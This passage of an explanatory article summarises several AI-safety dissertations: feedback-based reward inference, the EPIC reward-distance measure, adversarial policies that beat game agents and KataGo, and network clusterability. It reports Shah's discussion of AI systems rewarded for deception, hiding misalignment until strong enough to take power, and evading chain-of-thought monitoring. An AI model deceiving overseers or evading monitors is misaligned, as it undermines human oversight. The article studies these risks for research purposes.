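With an off switch, the options are to press it or do nothing. Pressing it maps to what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing maps to the robot's full plan:

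P(off) = exp(β × r(stop)) / [exp(β × r(stop)) + exp(β × r(carry on))].

Suppose β = 1 and the robot starts with equal odds that its plan is worth 2 more or 2 less than stopping. A person would press the switch 12% of the time if the plan were good and 88% of the time if it were bad. A press raises the probability that the plan is bad from 50% to 88%, and the robot can use this to avoid similar plans later.

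Other feedback fits the same form. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have taken. A push on a robot's arm is a choice among possible pushes, each of which corresponds to the robot's planned path bent smoothly through the position the arm is pushed to. Punishment means that the robot did worse than the person expected. The observed state in Shah's work also fits, after a small change to the mathematics.

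The formula doesn't supply the set of options, though, so a designer has to guess what alternatives the person had in mind. A wrong guess can make the robot infer the wrong reward function.

### Combining feedback and learning from the choice of type

If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward function, the robot can combine the pieces by multiplying their probabilities. Milli illustrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A hand-written reward function worked in two training scenes but could still lead to bad behavior in two new ones. Adding one improved path and one comparison ruled out every reward function that would have led to the wrong path in any of the four scenes.

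The robot can also choose which type of feedback to request. In grid-world simulations averaged over 50 true reward functions, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both led to smaller errors than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

When people can choose which type of feedback to give, their choice is also evidence of what they want. Suppose a robot is heading toward lava, and a person can either redirect it or switch it off. If every alternative route also crosses lava, a sensible person switches it off. A robot that takes into account why the person didn't redirect it becomes more confident that lava is bad than one that considers only the fact that it was switched off. But if people pick the type of feedback at random, the robot infers preferences from a choice that doesn't reveal any. Milli's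 simulations suggest that robots shouldn't assume the type of feedback is informative when people choose poorly between types.

### People who teach and people who give in

Milli and Dragan found that a robot can do worse if it expects people to teach it, even though the assistance game gives them a reason to teach. In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If both the grass and the pavement are allowed, someone who only wants to reach a destination is equally likely to take either, while a teacher would take the grass to show that it is allowed.

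Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero. If the person was just walking, a robot that assumed teaching may have wrongly ruled out that the grass is allowed.

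Milli and Dragan proved that, whenever a person and a robot share a payoff, a robot that expects ordinary behavior but meets a teacher does at least as well as one that expects a teacher but meets ordinary behavior. Their proof starts with an ordinary person and the robot best suited to them. Replacing the person with a teacher can't lower the payoff, because a teacher by definition adapts to that robot. Keeping the ordinary person and replacing the robot with one that expects a teacher can't raise the payoff, because the original robot was already the best response to that person.

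In data from human participants, the robot that interpreted people's actions as ordinary behavior did better even when people were trying to teach it. People varied in how much they taught, and a more accurate model of their actions did not necessarily help the robot infer their goals. This weakens the practical case for robots that rely on teaching, although people can still benefit from teaching a robot that isn't designed for it.

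To study temptation, Milli used an economic model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a person first picks a menu and later picks an item from it. Someone might choose a café that sells only salad over one that also sells cake, because they expect to give in to the cake. A person immune to temptation would never need to remove an option. Milli showed that people's choices between menus can reveal the preferences they had before temptation, but what they eventually consume can't. Her algorithm needs on the order of n² log n menu comparisons for n items, or n log n for an approximate answer. With 100 items, the approximate version needs about 100 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

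### Finding value in clicks

On social media, people reply in anger, click out of curiosity and watch videos they later regret, so their actions can't all be modeled as rational choices. Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt instead made one strong assumption, that a Twitter user who presses "See less often" on a tweet doesn't value that tweet. They used this to work out how much every other action reveals about what users value.

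As a simplified example, suppose users value half of all tweets and retweet 5% of all tweets, but retweet only 0.1% of the tweets they press the button on. If those tweets are typical of unvalued ones, then 0.5 × 0.1 / 5, or 1%, of retweets go to tweets the user doesn't value. Suppose users also click on 30% of all tweets and 24% of unvalued ones. Then 0.5 × 24 / 30, or 40%, of clicks go to unvalued tweets, so a click is much weaker evidence of value than a retweet.

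The researchers applied a fuller version of the model to millions of Twitter users. The model ranked retweets as stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies as stronger evidence than clicks, without anyone setting those weights by hand. To estimate some of the probabilities, the researchers compared randomly chosen recommendations with ones chosen by Twitter's algorithm and attributed the differences to value. Milli warns that this method is rough, because an algorithm built to attract clicks will attract more whether or not users value the content. The team assessed the model qualitatively, since higher engagement would not have shown that the model had measured value.

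### Shah at Google DeepMind

After Berkeley, Shah joined DeepMind's technical AGI safety team as a research scientist, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Shah now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and reports to Dragan, one of his former PhD advisers.

Shah's research has moved far from his thesis. He began the bias project because he expected a superintelligent system to maximize some utility function and thought people would need to give it the right one. By the 2020 AXRP interview, he no longer accepted that argument and was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for AGI alignment. He still thought AI systems should infer people's preferences as part of helping them, mostly by reading, asking questions and checking their plans with people.

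In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah called catastrophic misalignment plausible but probably avoidable with ordinary machine-learning research. One common argument is that developers will accidentally reward AI systems for deception, and that these systems will eventually seize power. Shah agrees that developers could easily reward deception by accident. But he expects training tasks to last a week or a month at most, so a system should learn to cheat for a high score over that period rather than plan a long-term takeover. He concedes that short-term deception might generalize to longer-term goals, and that a system might behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. His reply therefore shows that the argument is inconclusive, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is small.

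Shah is more optimistic than many colleagues about monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Today's standard networks can do only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row without writing something down, so they have to write out some of their reasoning on hard problems. Training on human writing makes that text readable. His median guess was that such monitoring would remain useful for another four or five years.

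Shah also thinks companies' safety commitments don't bind them and can become outdated. For example, a few years ago researchers favored training models on more writing about AI alignment. Many now want to remove it from the training data, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. Shah would rather have well-informed outside auditors inspect what companies do. His team only advises, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it.

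The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has criticized how Google DeepMind exercises this judgment. The company's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro relied on a cybersecurity test to rule out a dangerous level of ability, but omitted its numerical results. Shah answered that the test was still changing and robust enough for the decision, and that the report's main purpose was to record a formal finding of safety. Outsiders still cannot check that finding, which is a good argument for the auditors Shah wants.

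## Testing agents and looking inside networks: Gleave and Filan

Shah's and Milli's methods estimate what people want. Gleave and Filan studied how to check a system after training. Gleave divided this into checking whether the system has the right objective and whether it pursues that objective reliably, even when an opponent is trying to make it fail. Filan looked inside trained networks for groups of neurons that a researcher could understand one group at a time.

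### The distance between two reward functions

Researchers usually judge a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Gleave argues that this test can mislead. The policy may fail because the training went badly, even though the reward function was right. It may also succeed by luck when the reward function is wrong. Suppose someone likes café A best, then B, then C, but their robot has learned the order A, C, B. The robot still goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake until A closes and the robot goes to C.

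*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares reward functions directly. It first removes two kinds of difference that can never change the best policy: the scale of the rewards and "potential shaping", which moves reward earlier or later without changing how policies rank.

For example, suppose a coffee robot moves between a kitchen and a desk, and each step of delay halves the value of a reward. The first reward function gives 8 for taking a cup to the desk and 0 for everything else. The second gives 20 for the same trip but penalizes the robot for staying at the desk or leaving it.

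| Move | First function | Second function | First, stripped | Second, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in kitchen | 0 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Kitchen to desk | 8 | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Desk to kitchen | 0 | −8 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay at desk | 0 | −4 | −1 | −2 |

The second function doubles the rewards in the first, adds 4 when the robot arrives, and subtracts 8 if it leaves on the next step. The added 4 and the subtracted 8 cancel out, because discounting halves the value of a reward that comes one step later. Under both functions, the best policy is to keep going back for another cup.

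To strip out the shaping, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′, with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which is 0.5 in the example. E means the average, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Under the first function, the average reward for a random move is 0 from the desk, 4 from the kitchen and 2 overall. The reward for the delivery therefore becomes 8 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.

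EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ (rho) between the two stripped functions and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

In the table, the second stripped column is exactly twice the first, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. The distance is about 0.71 for uncorrelated functions and 1 for exact opposites.

Two reward functions can share a best policy in one environment and still differ under EPIC. In a small grid world, Gleave compared two reward functions that sent the robot along the same path, but one included a large penalty for stepping off one side. On a slippery floor, that penalty would make a detour worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the functions was 0.27, although a test on a dry floor could have shown no difference.

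### How well the distance predicts performance

Gleave tested EPIC on a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. He measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, trained policies on each, and scored the policies with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better. He also trained policies in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

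| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true reward | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
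| "Mirage" | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separated the good reward functions from the bad ones, including in the maze where it hadn't been measured. But the gap between the groups was so wide that the experiment gives little evidence of how well EPIC would rank functions of similar quality. All the learned functions came from synthetic data rather than human feedback.

Gleave designed Mirage to make the method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. A robot moving at random rarely finds that spot, so when Gleave sampled only random movement, the distance was 0.017, lower than for any learned function. The distances in the table come from a mixture of random and expert movement, which did reach the spot. Optimization will push a policy toward such places, so a small distance is reassuring only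 if the comparison covers the situations a policy might reach.

A theorem makes this dependence explicit. If a designer trains a perfect policy on the wrong reward function, the loss in true reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the true rewards. K is large if the policies often make moves that the comparison rarely sampled. The bound holds even if the environment changes, provided that K still covers the new behavior. Gleave's maze experiment didn't meet all the theorem's conditions, but the distance predicted performance anyway.

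Other researchers took up the measure. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used EPIC to compare the true reward with one derived from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) used the EPIC distance in a training objective, and *STARC* (2023) developed a more general framework for comparing reward functions.

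EPIC is least useful when nobody has the true reward to compare against. This is the case in most real tasks, and it is also when reward learning is most useful. EPIC can still show whether several learned reward functions agree, but they may all be wrong. Gleave partly addressed this by searching the functions equivalent to a learned one for the version that is easiest to read, then plotting it for a person to inspect.

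### Winning by confusing the victim

A system with the right objective can still pursue it badly. Earlier researchers had shown that tiny changes to the images a game-playing policy sees could make it fail, but an attacker usually can't edit what another agent sees. Gleave asked whether an attacker could cause similar failures just by moving around in the same environment.

Gleave used two-player games between simulated robots, including a soccer penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The victims were existing policies that had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps through self-play, practicing against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave froze one victim at a time and trained an attacker against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker received a positive reward for a win and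 a negative one for a loss or tie. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. In sumo, where falling means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

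The victims might simply have been unprepared for strange behavior. But opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, though they did better in the penalty shootout. A more direct test was to hide the attacker. Gleave fed the runner a fixed, typical starting position in place of the attacker's real one:

| Opponent | Runner's losses when it can see | Runner's losses when it can't |
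|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but when it couldn't see the attacker, its play recovered almost completely. The attacker had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, rather than by physically blocking it. An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average with more information, since it can ignore what doesn't help, but these victims couldn't ignore the attacker.

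Gleave next trained the runner further against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. He then trained a new attacker against the improved runner, and the new attacker won 99% of games. When the runner trained against both the original attacker and a normal blocker, a new attacker still won 88%. The extra training had some benefit, because the new attackers had to trip the runner instead of confusing it.

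### From simulated robots to Go

The robots were far below human ability, so better players might not have shared their weakness. To find out, Gleave and his colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their attacker trained for 0.3% as many steps as KataGo. It won 999 of 1,000 games against the network playing without search, which means without looking ahead. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players.

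The attacker was a terrible Go player, and human amateurs beat it easily. It claimed a small corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured those stones, but it predicted a win and passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, the scattered stones prevented it from scoring most of its territory. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games.

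This first attack was limited as evidence because it relied on how the rules score unfinished territory and became less effective as KataGo searched more. When KataGo searched 64 positions per move, which made it roughly as strong as the best human players, the attacker still won up to 54% of games, but at 128 positions it won fewer than 10%. With a hand-written rule against passing too early, KataGo beat the attacker in all 1,600 test games. The rule also lengthened the average game from 95 moves to 421, and writing it required expert knowledge of Go. Designers may lack comparable expertise in other domains.

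By 2023, the team had a much stronger attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the underlying weakness.

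In the dissertation, Gleave had tried a more general defense, training a policy against many opponents instead of one. In a simple game of laser tag, attackers needed about 15 million steps to beat a policy trained by self-play and about 40 million to beat one trained against 80 opponents. Training those opponents took about 80 times as much computation, and attackers still won eventually. In a second simple game, two opponents gave as much protection as 16, possibly because the game allowed fewer strategies. The defense mainly delays attackers, which is useful if the defender has more computing power or can limit how often outsiders play against the system.

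The Go results are strong evidence that excellent average performance doesn't guarantee good performance against a determined opponent. How common such failures are in other AI systems is less clear, because all the victims played games with a winner and a loser, most had learned by self-play, and the attackers could practice against a frozen copy. Gleave acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. But a separate team had beaten a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero in 65% of Go games even when the program searched 800 positions per move, so the problem wasn't just a bug in KataGo. And because the later attack transferred between programs, keeping a system private may not protect it if a similar one is public.

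### Dividing a network into groups

Playing against a system can reveal a failure without explaining its cause. Filan hoped trained networks might resemble computer programs built from separate parts. He and his colleagues looked for such parts in the connections between neurons, without first working out what any neuron does.

They treated each neuron as a point in a graph and each connection as a link. A link's strength is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so positive and negative weights of the same size count equally. In convolutional image networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, each point represents one filter's output channel instead of a single neuron.

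A good division keeps strong links inside groups and cuts only weak ones. The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures this:

n-cut = Σ (link strength leaving the group / total link strength attached to the group's neurons),

where the sum runs over all the groups, and a link inside a group counts twice because both its ends are there. Suppose neurons A and B share a link of 9, C and D share a link of 9, and B and C share a link of 2. Grouping A with B and C with D gives 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Grouping A with C and B with D cuts every link and gives 20/20 + 20/20 = 2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of link strength that leaves a group, here 10% and 100%.

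Finding the best division is impractical for large networks, so Filan used an approximate method called spectral clustering. It calculates a few eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links and uses them as coordinates for the neurons, so strongly linked neurons tend to be near each other. A standard algorithm then groups nearby points. Filan usually set the number of groups to 12.

Any network with uneven weights will divide into groups to some extent, so he compared each trained network with copies whose weights he had randomly shuffled within each layer. If the original has a lower n-cut than its copies, training must have arranged the weights into groups. In one test, he trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, and pruning, which removed 90% of the connections. Divided into ten groups, the networks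 had an average n-cut of 6.69, compared with 7.42 for the shuffled copies, and each network had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its copies.

That difference is reliable but small. On average, about 67% of a group's link strength went to other groups, compared with 74% after shuffling. The groups were far from the nearly separate modules of a well-organized program. When the networks were split into only two groups, none of the digit networks divided more cleanly than all of its shuffled copies.

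Larger networks gave mixed results. Filan took six networks from other researchers, all trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and all six were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Mid-sized networks he trained on smaller color images usually weren't more clusterable than theirs, unless he used both dropout and pruning. Networks also became clusterable when they memorized random labels, but not when the random data were too large to memorize. This suggests that clusterability comes from learning to fit the data, even if the network learns nothing meaningful.

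Filan also tried to make networks more clusterable by penalizing links between groups during training. In small pruned networks, this lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Starting training with stronger links inside preselected groups did not reduce accuracy, but it had much less effect in convolutional networks.

### Whether a group does one job

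Closely linked neurons in a group may do different jobs. If they do, studying the groups one at a time won't explain the network. To test for this, Filan and his colleagues compared each group's neurons in a given layer with 19 random sets of the same size from that layer.

In one test, they disabled a group and measured how far accuracy fell. Unusually many groups were more important than random sets of neurons, though the typical group often wasn't. In another test, they generated an image to excite a whole group at once. This generally worked better for the groups than for random sets, which suggests that neurons in a group respond to related features.

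However, the groups did not specialize in particular kinds of object. If one group handled dogs, disabling it should have harmed the recognition of dogs much more than cars. The damage was generally spread across kinds of object at least as evenly as when random sets of neurons were disabled, and often more evenly. Some groups might also have contained near-duplicate neurons, which would respond alike without doing a distinct job. Networks trained without dropout should have fewer duplicates, but they still had important and coherent groups, so duplication probably doesn't explain everything. None of these tests identified what a group does.

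### A network that misjudges its own reward

Filan's last study, with Gleave and another colleague, examined networks that predict reward in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 and everything else earns 0. By the usual standard, one network had learned the reward very well. Its mean squared error on new examples from the same data was 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average.

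The network had not learned the idea of reaching the coin. When the researchers edited images so that the character jumped up to the coin rather than landing on it, the predicted reward averaged 0.15 instead of 10. Pairs of images made of random colored dots scored 7 to 10 on average. A network trained for longer had lower error on ordinary examples but gave random dots average scores of 40 to 71.

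The researchers also tried to read the distance between character and coin from the network's internal activity, but got only a rough estimate. The network might have stored the distance in a form their method couldn't detect, but the edited images show that it didn't use the distance correctly. Training it to give zero reward to misleading images mostly fixed the problem with random dots but not the one with upward jumps.

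An agent that pursued this network's predictions might do well in the ordinary game but fill its view with random dots if given the chance. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The danger is the same as with Gleave's Mirage, but here it arose without anyone designing it. Standard tools for examining networks helped the researchers find the errors but not explain how the network worked.

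When Filan filed the dissertation in 2024, it was still unclear how to apply the clustering method to transformers, the networks behind large language models. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, don't obviously translate into a graph of neurons. Filan also doubted that single neurons were the right units, and suggested building the graph from patterns of activity that are easier to interpret.

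### FAR.AI, AXRP and MATS

Gleave founded the nonprofit FAR.AI in 2022. Its website hosts example games from the Go attack. FAR.AI also researches the safeguards of AI models by testing them. Gleave sits on the board of METR, where Chan worked.

Filan has hosted AXRP, a podcast of long interviews with AI safety researchers, since December 2020, more than three years before he finished the PhD. He has also worked at MATS, a program that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors.
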